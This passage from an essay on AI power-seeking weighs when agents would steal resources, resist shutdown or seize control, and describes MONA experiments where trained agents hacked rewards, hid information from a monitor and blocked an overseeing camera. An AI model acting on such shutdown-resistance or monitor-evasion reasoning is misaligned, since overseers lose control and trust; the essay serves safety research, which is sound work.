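Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He considers what he calls a random agent, whose goals satisfy three conditions. No outcome is likelier than another to be the one it values highly, no pattern of values is ruled out, and it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. This gives four ways in which position A can be more powerful than position B:

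| How A compares with B | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely A than B |
| A extends the range of B in every direction | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers a relabeled copy of everything B offers, and more | At least as likely A as B |
| A extends a relabeled copy of B in every direction | More likely A than B |

Survival roughly fits the first row, and usually the second. A living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, but it also has other options. Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney allows that an agent that stays alive and does nothing can get the same outcome as if it had died, whereas Gallow treats these as different worlds, either of which Sia might prefer. Proxy goals such as collecting keys seem closer to Tarsney's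 description, since an agent that cares only about collecting keys values two worlds equally if it collects the same keys in both.

General resources such as money, energy and computing power can fit the second row, because they may help an agent pursue any goal. Tarsney says this connection is more tenuous, since supposing that a resource helps with every goal takes a good deal of idealization.

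Gallow points out that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without incurring costs, it is useful to have, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results aren't empty, because they imply that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power. Suppose an agent values its current position at 0.5, a more powerful one at 0.8 and a bad outcome at 0. It will try for the more powerful position as long as the chance of the bad outcome is below 37.5%. A real agent might find power useful to have but not worth the attempt to get it.

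A more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely offers everything the other does and more. Allowing relabeled copies makes more positions comparable but still leaves many pairs unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of positions could predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

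| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind is more common.

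The problem largely disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected value could not be in a better position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be most informative about AI systems capable enough to have a good chance of gaining it. Even then, an agent might not seek such power if its prospects were already very good, like the agent that is 99.9% sure its car is red, or if trying would sacrifice too much of what it values.

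Absolute power in this sense needn't come at anyone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney thinks the results may be relatively weak evidence about what future AI agents will do if their world is more like the present one, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is risky. He also doesn't claim that their goals will be close to random, and he allows that training might reliably produce agents with little interest in power.

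## Does a planner pursue everything it finds useful?

A planner doesn't pursue everything that would help it, because it also considers what it would have to give up, what happens if it fails and what else it could do. Premise 4 is that the benefit of general means, such as resources and continued operation, outweighs what the agent gives up and risks to get them. This condition is easy to meet for some ways of acquiring these things and much harder for others. The blue-light agent, for example, should ask for a second lamp even if its operators will almost certainly say no, but it shouldn't risk losing its light by stealing the money for one unless the theft is more likely than not to succeed.

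### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that resources, technology and so on would be valuable for an agent to have, and the second is that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

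People often blur the two claims by saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something. Gallow warns that they tend to argue for the first claim, which is easier to establish, and then draw conclusions about behaviour that follow only from the second. Suppose an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

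Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with such small downsides that it would nearly always be willing to accept them. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because greater ability reduces the time and materials a plan uses, whatever the agent wants. If the blue-light agent could earn its money in 2 days instead of 10, it would get 98 × 2 = 196 units rather than 180. But if it dislikes deceiving people, greater ability doesn't make deception less unpleasant, although it may help the agent find a plan that doesn't require any.

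Thorstad draws a similar distinction and adds a third, stronger claim:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

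Thorstad mostly doesn't dispute Goal Realization, though *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions whether existing accounts of what "promoting" a goal means can support the more dangerous conclusions. His main objection is to the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help achieve a goal. An agent usually has several goals, and it won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

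The example shows that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. It is weaker evidence about what an agent with odd proxy goals would do, because Thorstad's values stop him and such an agent may not share them. An agent that valued only keys and blue light would object to robbing a bank only because it might get caught.

Thorstad points out that an AI could count as misaligned for valuing people drinking green tea slightly too much, which would hardly lead it to disempower anyone. He suggests two ways misalignment could be serious enough to do so. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent sees much less harm in people losing power than it should. In rapid swamping, it sees the harm but values something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm.

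Suppose the blue-light agent counts people losing control as a loss of 1,000 units. If it only values looking at its own light, 100 days of control over people could not make up for that loss. But if it gains one unit per lamp for each day the lamp shines, and control would let it run 100 lamps for 90 days, it would gain 9,000 units, far more than the loss.

Even a little concern for others can affect what an agent does when disregarding them wouldn't gain it much. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

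Thorstad expects language models to have competing values of this kind. He considers Stuart Russell's scenario of an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. As with the key game, this answer shows that the model recognises the objection, but it is much harder to show that the objection would stop the model from acting.

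### Carlsmith's account of incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the decision into parts in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks that people who worry about AI risk, including himself in earlier work, have too often stopped at the point that an AI would have some incentive to seek power. His essay also sets conditions on how the AI plans and how far ahead it cares. For an AI that meets them, he compares its best plan for "going rogue", meaning seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best plan that doesn't involve this. The result depends on five things:

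- satisfaction, or how good the ordinary option is from the AI's point of view
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would get
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she could spend only on the run, under a false identity. She may also be reluctant to lie and steal, and afraid of prison.

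If the AI weighs outcomes by their probability, it should make the attempt when:

(chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure) − inhibition > value of the ordinary option

This is stricter than Carlsmith's framework. He assumes only that the AI gives more weight to more likely results, and he allows for motives that don't fit neatly into any one term, such as not wanting to be greedy.

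Suppose the blue-light agent can get the money for its second lamp only by taking it from its operators' account, which requires 10 days. If it succeeds, it gets 180 units, after allowing for the lost days. If it fails, the operators remove the light for good and it gets 0. It can get 100 units by leaving the money alone, so the attempt gets it more units on average only if the chance of success exceeds 100/180, or about 56%.

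At a 70% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 180 = 126 units, or 26 more than the ordinary option. An inhibition worth more than 26 units will therefore prevent the attempt, assuming the agent minds stealing equally whether or not it succeeds.

The required chance of success is very sensitive to the details. Each row below the first changes one thing about the example:

| Situation | Chance of success needed |
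|---|---|
| No inhibition, and failure yields 0 | 56% |
| The agent has an inhibition worth 40 units | 78% |
| The operators will provide a second lamp from day 51 anyway | 83% |
| The money adds only a fifth to the value of each day | 93% |
| Failure costs the agent only the 10 days | 11% |

Promising the agent a lamp works by raising its satisfaction with the ordinary option from 100 units to 50 + (50 × 2) = 150. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that developers should consider satisfying unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously and satisfying the preferences doesn't make it less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitious. Leaving such preferences unsatisfied can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

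Promises and punishments have less effect on an agent that is about to lose everything it values. In the earlier shutdown example, the agent could get 98 units instead of 30 by spending 2 days preventing its shutdown. If the attempt might fail, the agent should look at the light for 28 days first, so that failure still leaves it with 28 units. It then risks 2 units for a chance to gain 68, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above about 3%. An inhibition could still stop the agent, but at a 70% chance of success it would have to outweigh an expected gain of 47 units.

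This assumes that an agent facing shutdown has almost nothing to lose. Suppose the operators immediately restart 80% of agents that shut down quietly, but never restart one that resisted. Shutting down quietly is then worth 30 + (0.8 × 70) = 86 units, and resisting is better only if it has at least an 83% chance of success. So premise 4 is usually easier to satisfy for avoiding shutdown than for stealing resources, but mainly because shutdown is usually so bad for the agent.

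We also need to estimate how likely agents are to have inhibitions. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when power would get it more of what it wants. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power for its own sake. Agents might therefore still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, although we could no longer be certain that any particular agent would.

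That is a reasonable assumption about agents we know nothing about. It fits trained agents less well, because developers often train them not to lie, steal or exceed their permissions. Inhibitions against these acts should therefore be more common than attractions to them, unless the training also happens to reward them. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose if it fails. He leaves this open because the answer depends on what agents want and what they would risk.

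### Several proxies in one agent

The examples so far mostly involve an agent with one proxy goal, but a trained agent may have many. Having more proxies can make an agent more or less likely to seek general means, depending on what the proxies are.

Suppose an agent has ten proxy goals, each worth 0.1 units a day for 100 days, and that 10 days of work would earn enough money to double the value of all ten. If the agent gives up only those 10 days, each proxy goes from 10 units to 18, and the total goes from 100 to 180. The total is the same for an agent that gets all its value from the blue light.

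The difference appears when the work also includes a chore that the agent dislikes by 20 units, however many proxies it has. One proxy adds a gain of only 8 units, which isn't enough to justify the chore. Three add 24 units, which is enough, and all ten add 80. To remove the incentive, operators would have to find and remove eight of the ten proxies. If they removed only seven, the agent would care about far fewer things but still want the money.

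Other proxies may rule out the route to the money. Suppose an agent's score for a plan is a weighted average of how well the plan does on three proxies: blue light, keys and keeping accurate records. The quickest way to get the money is to falsify a record, which this agent strongly dislikes:

| Plan | Light (weight 0.5) | Keys (weight 0.3) | Accurate records (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
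| Do without the money | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Falsify a record and get the money in 10 days | 180 | 180 | −300 | 84 |
| Earn the money honestly in 40 days | 120 | 120 | 100 | 116 |

Accurate records have only a fifth of the weight, but that is enough to prevent the falsification because the agent scores a false record as extremely bad. If it gave the falsification plan a score of 0 for accurate records, the plan's total would be 144 and the agent would falsify the record. The agent still values money and earns it the slow way, because that scores higher than going without.

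A proxy goal that sounds like a moral rule may not constrain an agent as a rule would. If the agent wants to maximize the number of accurate records, it might falsify one record if doing so let it correct a thousand others. It would reliably refuse only if it cared about not being the one who falsifies records. Carlsmith accordingly compares inhibitions to rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". Training that rewards accurate records could plausibly produce either concern, and an observer might not be able to tell which one the agent had until it got the chance to trade one false record for many true ones.

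This all assumes that the agent combines its proxies into one score. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how training shapes values, suggests that the learned values within a large neural network may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with each other. If so, the proxies' weights alone wouldn't determine what the agent does. Even a weak concern for accurate records might be able to veto the falsification, or the other values might get it to agree by promising to spend some of the money on better record-keeping. The values would probably agree more easily on getting money than on how to spend it.

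### When many easy routes are open

The agent that wouldn't falsify a record found another way to get its money, and Carlsmith thinks that inhibitions generally matter less when an agent has many easy routes to what it wants. Suppose there are ten ways to get the money, and each has an independent 80% chance of involving something the agent refuses to do. The chance that it refuses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it will probably find a route it can accept.

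Carlsmith uses this point to explain why older arguments about AI risk often included so little about the downsides of seeking power. They tended to assume that a superintelligent AI would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. If the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, it would almost certainly succeed, so the risk of failure would matter little. It could also probably find a way that was compatible with its inhibitions. It would then only need to value the result slightly more than its best alternative.

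An AI could be able to take over easily without having many ways to do it. If it had one almost certain route, the risk of failure would give it little reason to hold back, but a single inhibition could still stop it. Carlsmith notes this difference but expects ease and number of routes to go together, since a plan that is very likely to work usually has to be robust to many obstacles.

The worry about inhibitions is often called the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. For example, if developers train an AI never to lie, it may find a way to mislead people that doesn't fall under its own concept of lying. Carlsmith thinks this may be easier to deal with than it sounds, as long as developers have good control over which inhibitions the AI ends up with. They could then give it several, including inhibitions against manipulating people, hacking, doing anything the developers would disapprove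 of, and taking over.

The calculation about ten routes assumed that each route had a separate chance of being acceptable. A broad inhibition against doing anything the operators would disapprove of could instead block all the dishonest routes at once, even if there were a hundred more. But this relies on the AI understanding the inhibition roughly as its developers do, and it is hard to know how often training achieves that.

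Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would necessarily have such an overwhelming advantage, though he finds it disturbingly plausible if progress is very fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would exist, and some of them might be monitoring the strongest system or working for its competitors. The strongest system might then need their help to take over, and would have to share the gains. If the blue-light agent had to give half the benefit of the stolen money to an accomplice, it would get 90 × 1.5 = 135 units, and the theft would need a 74% chance of success instead of 56%.

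However, Carlsmith thinks that relying on AI systems to restrain one another would also leave people vulnerable, because several might cooperate against their operators, or each might stop following instructions for its own reasons. So he is more optimistic about avoiding a single all-powerful AI than about avoiding every situation where people depend on what powerful AIs choose to do.

### Asking for more and taking control

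Agents can also gather resources without harming anyone. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a way of pursuing money. Far fewer people pursue it by robbing banks, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because they don't expect to succeed, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

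An AI that asks its operators for more computing time is seeking resources in the same sense that Thorstad is when he expects his salary. Premise 4 is very easy to satisfy here. Suppose the blue-light agent can spend a day asking for a second lamp, which it will get immediately if the operators agree. It gets 99 × 2 = 198 units if they agree, 99 if they refuse, and 100 if it doesn't ask. It should therefore ask if the chance of a yes is more than about 1%.

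An agent that asks first may still steal later. If the operators say no, the agent has lost one day and faces almost the same choice as before. At a 70% chance of success, stealing the money would still be worth 0.7 × 178 = 124.6 units, compared with 99 for giving up. The operators would have to refuse the request to find out whether the agent accepts their decisions or asked first only because a refusal would set it back just one day.

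Taking control from people is usually much harder to justify, even by the agent's own standards. Suppose the operators say yes, so the agent expects 198 units. Suppose also that taking control of them would raise this to 200 by making sure nobody ever removed a lamp. If failure would leave the agent with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. Even if success were certain, an inhibition worth more than 2 units would prevent the attempt.

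The result is very different for the agent that values every shining lamp, because control over people would be worth 9,000 units to it. It should be willing to give up its 198 units for a just over 2% chance of success, unless it also has a very strong inhibition against taking control.

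## Do short-term, local or easily satisfied goals remove the incentive?

Premise 2 is that the agent's proxy goals concern outcomes beyond the present moment. An agent that cares only about the near future has much less reason to gather resources, because they may not become useful in time. It can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it can wait to act until the shutdown is close. Goals can also be limited in other ways that remove some convergent subgoals but not others.

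### How far ahead the agent has to care

An agent's horizon of concern is how far into the future it cares about outcomes, and a myopic agent has a short one. This is separate from how many steps ahead it searches when it compares plans, so a myopic agent can be an excellent planner. It may predict next year's events accurately and give them no weight when it chooses what to do.

In the blue-light example, the agent could spend 10 days earning money for a second lamp, which would double the value of each later day. If it cares about the next H days, looking at the light from the start gives it H units, and earning the money first gives it 2 × (H − 10). Earning the money first is better only if H is more than 20.

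If the agent instead cares about all future days but discounts them by a factor of γ a day, the two plans are worth:

looking from the start = 1 + γ + γ² + …

earning the money first = 2 × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + …)

The second total is 2γ¹⁰ times the first, so earning the money gives the higher total only if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.933. At that value, a day of light is worth half as much if it comes ten days later, so doubling the light only just makes up for the wait.

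If the agent makes its plan on the first day, it needs an even longer horizon to benefit from preventing the shutdown. It gets 30 units if it lets its operators switch it off after day 30, and H − 2 units if it spends two days preventing this, where H is its horizon in days. So it gets more units by preventing the shutdown only if H is greater than 32.

However, that calculation assumes that the agent's horizon ends on a fixed date. An agent might instead always care about only the next five days. It would ignore the shutdown for four weeks. On the morning of day 29, it would start preventing the shutdown, because that would take two days and leave three days of light within its horizon, while looking at the light until the shutdown would give it only two. It would never earn the money, because that takes ten days whenever it starts.

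Discounting gives a similar result. An agent that waits until day 29 gives up 1 + γ and gains γ² + γ³ + …, which is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.707. If it had to act on the first day, γ would have to be above about 0.934.

The operators would therefore learn very little about what the agent would do on day 29 from watching it during the first four weeks. Making the shutdown harder to prevent would help more. If prevention took ten days instead of two, the agent would have a reason to attempt it only if it cared about more than the next 20 days. If the operators gave it less notice than it needed, it could not prevent the shutdown however far ahead it cared about. The same reasoning applies if they plan to change the agent's goals on day 31 instead of switching it off.

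Short-sightedness can also lower the share of random goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a doorway to a room with several resting states. If it counts only the next state's reward, it compares shutdown with the doorway. When rewards are random, each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent avoids shutdown for half of goals, however many states lie beyond the doorway.

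For agents between this one and a very patient one, the share depends on both the discount factor and the size of the room. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the room has k resting states, the share of goals that favour the room is:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × k/(k + 1)

| Discount factor | 3 resting states | 99 resting states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
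| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| Close to 1 | 75% | 99% |

So an extremely short-sighted agent with random goals has no general tendency to avoid shutdown, but a particular agent may still avoid it. For example, one that values blue light will go through the doorway if there is a blue light in it.

### Acts, cues and targets

A goal can be limited in what it covers as well as in how far ahead it extends. The table gives some examples:

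| The agent's goal | Subgoals that lose their use | Subgoals that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| Bow whenever the blue light comes on | Staying in operation; most resources | Whatever it needs in order to bow |
| Touch the lamp that is lit now | A second lamp; staying in operation after this one goes out | Keeping this lamp lit and within reach |
| Keep one particular lamp lit for years | More lamps | Spare bulbs; a backup battery; a caretaker, which may be the agent itself |
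| See 20 days of light in total | Anything that helps only after the twentieth day | Staying in operation until then; insurance against losing the light |
| Deliver milk as soon as possible | Stockpiles; new technology; slow self-improvement | Quick shortcuts; staying in operation until the delivery |

The first goal concerns the agent's own acts. According to Carlsmith, the usual argument that an AI would seek power applies only if part of its motivation focuses on causing outcomes in the world. A rule about bowing doesn't meet this condition. It covers only what the agent does while running, so the agent doesn't break it by being switched off.

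A small change in the goal can bring the incentive back. An agent that wants to bow as many times as possible has a reason to keep running, because it can then bow more. Carlsmith gives a subtler example, an AI that wants to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. The judge doesn't exist, so its approval is not an outcome in the world. But if the judge would approve of the AI bringing about some outcome, the AI has a reason to seek power that would help it do so.

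The second goal is contact with a cue that is present now. In the rat experiments, the lever stayed in the cage for eight seconds, so a planner that valued touching only that lever, and only while it was there, would gain nothing from plans that took longer. But it isn't clear that attachments to cues are usually this narrow. Sign-tracking rats also work to obtain the cue when it is absent, which suggests that they value future contact with it.

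Goals with a fixed target are easier to calculate. Suppose the blue-light agent wants a certain total amount of light within its 100 days and doesn't care how soon it gets it. It can earn the money, prevent the shutdown after day 30, or do both:

| Total light wanted | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 units | Neither |
| 31 to 40 units | Earn the money or prevent the shutdown |
| 41 to 98 units | Prevent the shutdown |
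| 99 to 176 units | Both |

An agent that wants 40 units can earn the money, look at the light at the doubled rate for 20 days, and then let its operators switch it off. Having more resources removes its reason to keep running, whereas it strengthened that reason in the earlier example with no target.

An agent with an easy target may still want to improve its chance of reaching it. Suppose an agent wants 20 units of light, which it values at 20, and there is a 10% chance that its lamp will break for good before it gets them. A spare lamp would cut this chance to 1%, which is worth 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 units to the agent. Earning the money for the spare takes 10 days. The agent has 30 days and needs only 20 of them to look at the light, so it can spend the other 10 working without giving up anything it values.

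For this reason, an agent that has one modest goal and nothing else to do is less reassuring than it sounds. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded. But if the blue-light agent disliked work and lost 0.2 units for each day of it, it would lose 2 units over the 10 days and would not bother with the spare lamp.

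It also matters whether anything can undo the agent's success. Once the agent has seen 20 days of light, it has nothing left to check except its own count. An agent that wants a car to stay red always has more to check, because the car could still change color.

Gallow's milk agent is different because delay itself makes its score worse. It will use a resource only if the resource saves more time than it takes to get. If walking home from the shop takes 20 minutes, the agent should spend 3 minutes borrowing a bicycle that gets it home in 8, but not an hour earning money for a taxi.

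The milk agent does have a reason to avoid being switched off on the way home, because being switched off would stop it from delivering the milk. If a ten-second lie would keep it running, and it had no objection to lying, it would lie. After the delivery, it would have no further reason to resist being switched off.

### Would AI systems have short-term goals?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks short-term, local or easily satisfied goals might remove the incentive. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that an agent has a reason to alter the universe drastically only if it gives enough weight to very distant outcomes compared with near ones. Omohundro's chess robot wanted money for books and tutors, but a player who cares most about winning the current timed game should not spend time gathering resources.

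Grace says an AI could get long-term goals either because people train it to have them or because they arise unintentionally. She doubts that people have much economic reason to train for them. People often have goals years in advance but rarely a hundred years in advance, so they may not pay for systems that care about the next century. She also says it isn't clear that training for fairly short-term goals naturally produces agents with very long-term ones, though it might. If she is right, there could be many capable agents that work on near-term problems and have no incentive to pursue large, long-term schemes.

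This is a good reason to doubt that most AI systems would want to take over the universe, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would pursue smaller schemes. If AI systems plan for the periods that people usually care about, their horizons will be months or years, far longer than the 20 or 32 days in the blue-light example. Grace presents her arguments as gaps in the case for AI risk, some of which others may be able to fill.

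Carlsmith argues that an AI has an incentive to seek power only if its concern extends far enough into the future for it to gain the power and then use it for something it values. If an AI has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it.

He partly agrees with Grace. He sees no strong argument that AI systems with unlimited horizons would be commercially useful, since people don't usually want an AI that makes them as much money as possible over all time. He also thinks many useful tasks are so short that even a highly competent agent would have little reason to acquire power on a large scale. But he finds it hard to say in general whether an AI's horizon will be long enough to give it a reason to seek power, because this depends on what kind of power is available and how quickly the AI can get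 and use it.

### When a short horizon isn't enough

Suppose a resource takes d days to get and then multiplies the value of each day by m. Getting it pays if the agent's horizon is longer than d × m/(m − 1) days, or if its daily discount factor is above m^(−1/d). The agent can therefore be much more short-sighted if it gets the resource quickly or gains a lot from it:

| Days to get the resource | Effect on the value of each day | Horizon has to exceed | Or discount factor has to exceed |
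|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Doubles it | 20 days | 0.933 |
| 10 | Multiplies it by 10 | About 11 days | 0.794 |
| 2 | Doubles it | 4 days | 0.707 |
| 1 | Multiplies it by 10 | About 1.1 days | 0.1 |

If an agent works faster than people, it could do a great deal of planning and acquire many resources within a time horizon that seems short to them. But resources always take some time to become useful, and Carlsmith expects many of the most worrying forms of power-seeking to need a fair amount of patience.

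Carlsmith also describes an exotic possibility in which power doesn't have to be useful within the agent's time horizon. An AI that cares only about the next few minutes might suspect that it is in a simulation and will be rewarded or punished almost at once according to whether it helps another AI take over. It might then help even though it doesn't care what happens after the takeover. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a central case.

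Some useful work may need agents that care about the longer term. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over the next five years and managing a retirement portfolio. A long task doesn't always require an agent that cares about the long term, because people could divide the task into short pieces and judge the agent on each one. Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI systems that care only about the short term. But someone still has to choose the pieces, and much of a capable agent's value might come from letting it choose them.

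Developers already have a practical reason to judge an agent's work step by step. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, a single reward at the end of a task becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as the task gets longer. Researchers are therefore working on ways to reward the steps themselves. Rewarding steps doesn't necessarily make an agent short-sighted, because the usual training methods still reinforce a step for the rewards that come after it.

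Finally, an agent may have one long-term proxy goal among many short-term ones. Suppose it has ten proxies, each worth 0.1 units a day. Nine concern only today, while the tenth concerns the next 100 days. If the agent starts earning money today, the nine short-term proxies lose a total of 0.9 units, but the total for the long-term one rises from 10 units to 18, so the agent starts work. The next morning it has much the same choice, and again gives up only one day of the short-term proxies by working, so it continues until it has the money.

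If the agent adds its proxies into a single score, a long-term proxy needs only slightly more than 1.2% of the total weight to produce this result. An agent with 50 equally weighted proxies gives each one 2%. If each proxy has an independent 5% chance of being long-term, there is about a 92% chance that at least one is.

The assumption that the proxies are independent matters a lot here. If something about training makes an agent's goals short-term, it might affect all 50 proxies at once. But unintended long-term goals are also possible. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is trained to be harmless and takes this to include avoiding harm in the distant future.

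### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a training method that might help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of its steps are needed to make the strategy work. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces each action only for its own reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

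ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions

MONA: reward for this action + overseer's approval of this action

Without the approval, this would be the same as training with a discount factor of 0. The approval lets the agent learn to take actions that help in the long run, as long as the overseer can see why they would help. The overseer may consult experts, set up a prediction market or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action.

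Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate situation, the reward for that action and the overseer's approval. It has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, because these don't affect the quantity it is maximizing. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control later situations and rewards too. A MONA agent would therefore gain nothing in training by preparing to prevent next week's shutdown, unless the overseer approved of the preparation. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about what it was doing now.

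The researchers tried the method in three settings. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

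In the second setting, a language model summarized a loan application and then used the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. It scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. The MONA model's score was close to the best possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application made no real difference to its performance.

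The third setting is the closest to the shutdown example. An agent in a small grid world earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the game continues and it can score again. A second point is worth up to 100 extra steps, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent should block the camera. Agents trained to take more future steps into account did so, whereas the fully myopic MONA agent pushed in one box and ended the game.

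*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's published data for a neural-network version of this game. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

These experiments are good evidence that rewarding actions separately can stop an agent from learning some long-term strategies, but they are small. The two language-model settings had only two steps each. The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but ended up bidding against each other, just as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training set-up, but it also shows that training for long-term reward doesn't always produce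 the long-term strategy.

#### The overseer's part

MONA relies heavily on the overseer. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the task. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this helped the copy make a more profitable decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers predict whether an action will be useful instead of rewarding it for its observed results.

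A real overseer's predictions will contain mistakes. The original experiments suggest that even fairly inaccurate predictions can be good enough, but Heath had less success when he replaced perfect approval in the camera game with approval that a simple program had learned from examples. His best such agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and he ran most versions only once, so his results are weak evidence about how well learned approval could work.

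Even when the method works as intended, it may also make an agent less capable. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved of the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring for bad behaviour is usually enough. They present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among the methods for dealing with deceptive agents.

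MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that just looks up the expected answers. A shorter training horizon also doesn't always reduce long-term success. In a simple example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that counts only the next reward gets a total of 91, while one that counts the next two gets −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly stumble on a harmful long-term strategy, though they think this is much less likely than an agent finding one by optimizing for it.

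#### Short-sighted training and long-term goals

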